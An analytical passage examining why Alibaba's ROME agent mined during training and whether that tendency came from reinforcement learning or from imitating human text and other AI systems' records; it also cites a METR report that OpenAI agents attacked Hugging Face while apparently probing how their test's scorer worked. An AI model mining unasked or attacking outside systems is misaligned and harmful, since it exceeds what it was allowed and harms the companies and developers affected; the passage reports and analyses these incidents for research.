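The team's explanation relies on the mining having happened during reinforcement learning. That is suggestive, but an agent can do something during reinforcement learning that it learned earlier, and ROME had already been through a good deal of imitation. The team started from an existing Qwen model and trained it further on text about programming, drawn partly from about a million public code repositories. It then trained the model on records of stronger AI systems, including a Qwen model and Claude, carrying out tasks, and fine-tuned it on selected examples before starting reinforcement learning. ROME could have picked up a tendency to mine at any of these stages.

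If rewards had taught the agent to mine, we would expect mining to become more common as training went on. The team says the violations followed no clear pattern over time, which is slight evidence against the reward explanation. However, the team doesn't say how many episodes there were, and a steady rise could be hard to see if there were only a few.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to want to understand how their test's scorer worked. This suggests a goal connected with reward more than the mining does. But people also like to know how an examiner will mark them, and we can't tell from an agent's apparent motive which kind of training produced it.

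Both incidents are strong evidence that agents sometimes do goal-like things their developers neither asked for nor wanted, but neither shows that the agents inherited a goal from human data. The Alibaba team could test this by running copies of ROME saved after each stage of training, in a sealed environment, on the tasks that came before the mining. If only the final copy mined, reinforcement learning would be the likely source. If the copy from before reinforcement learning mined just as often, the team would have to look at what that copy had imitated, and test the original Qwen base model to see whether the tendency came from human text or from the records of other AI systems.
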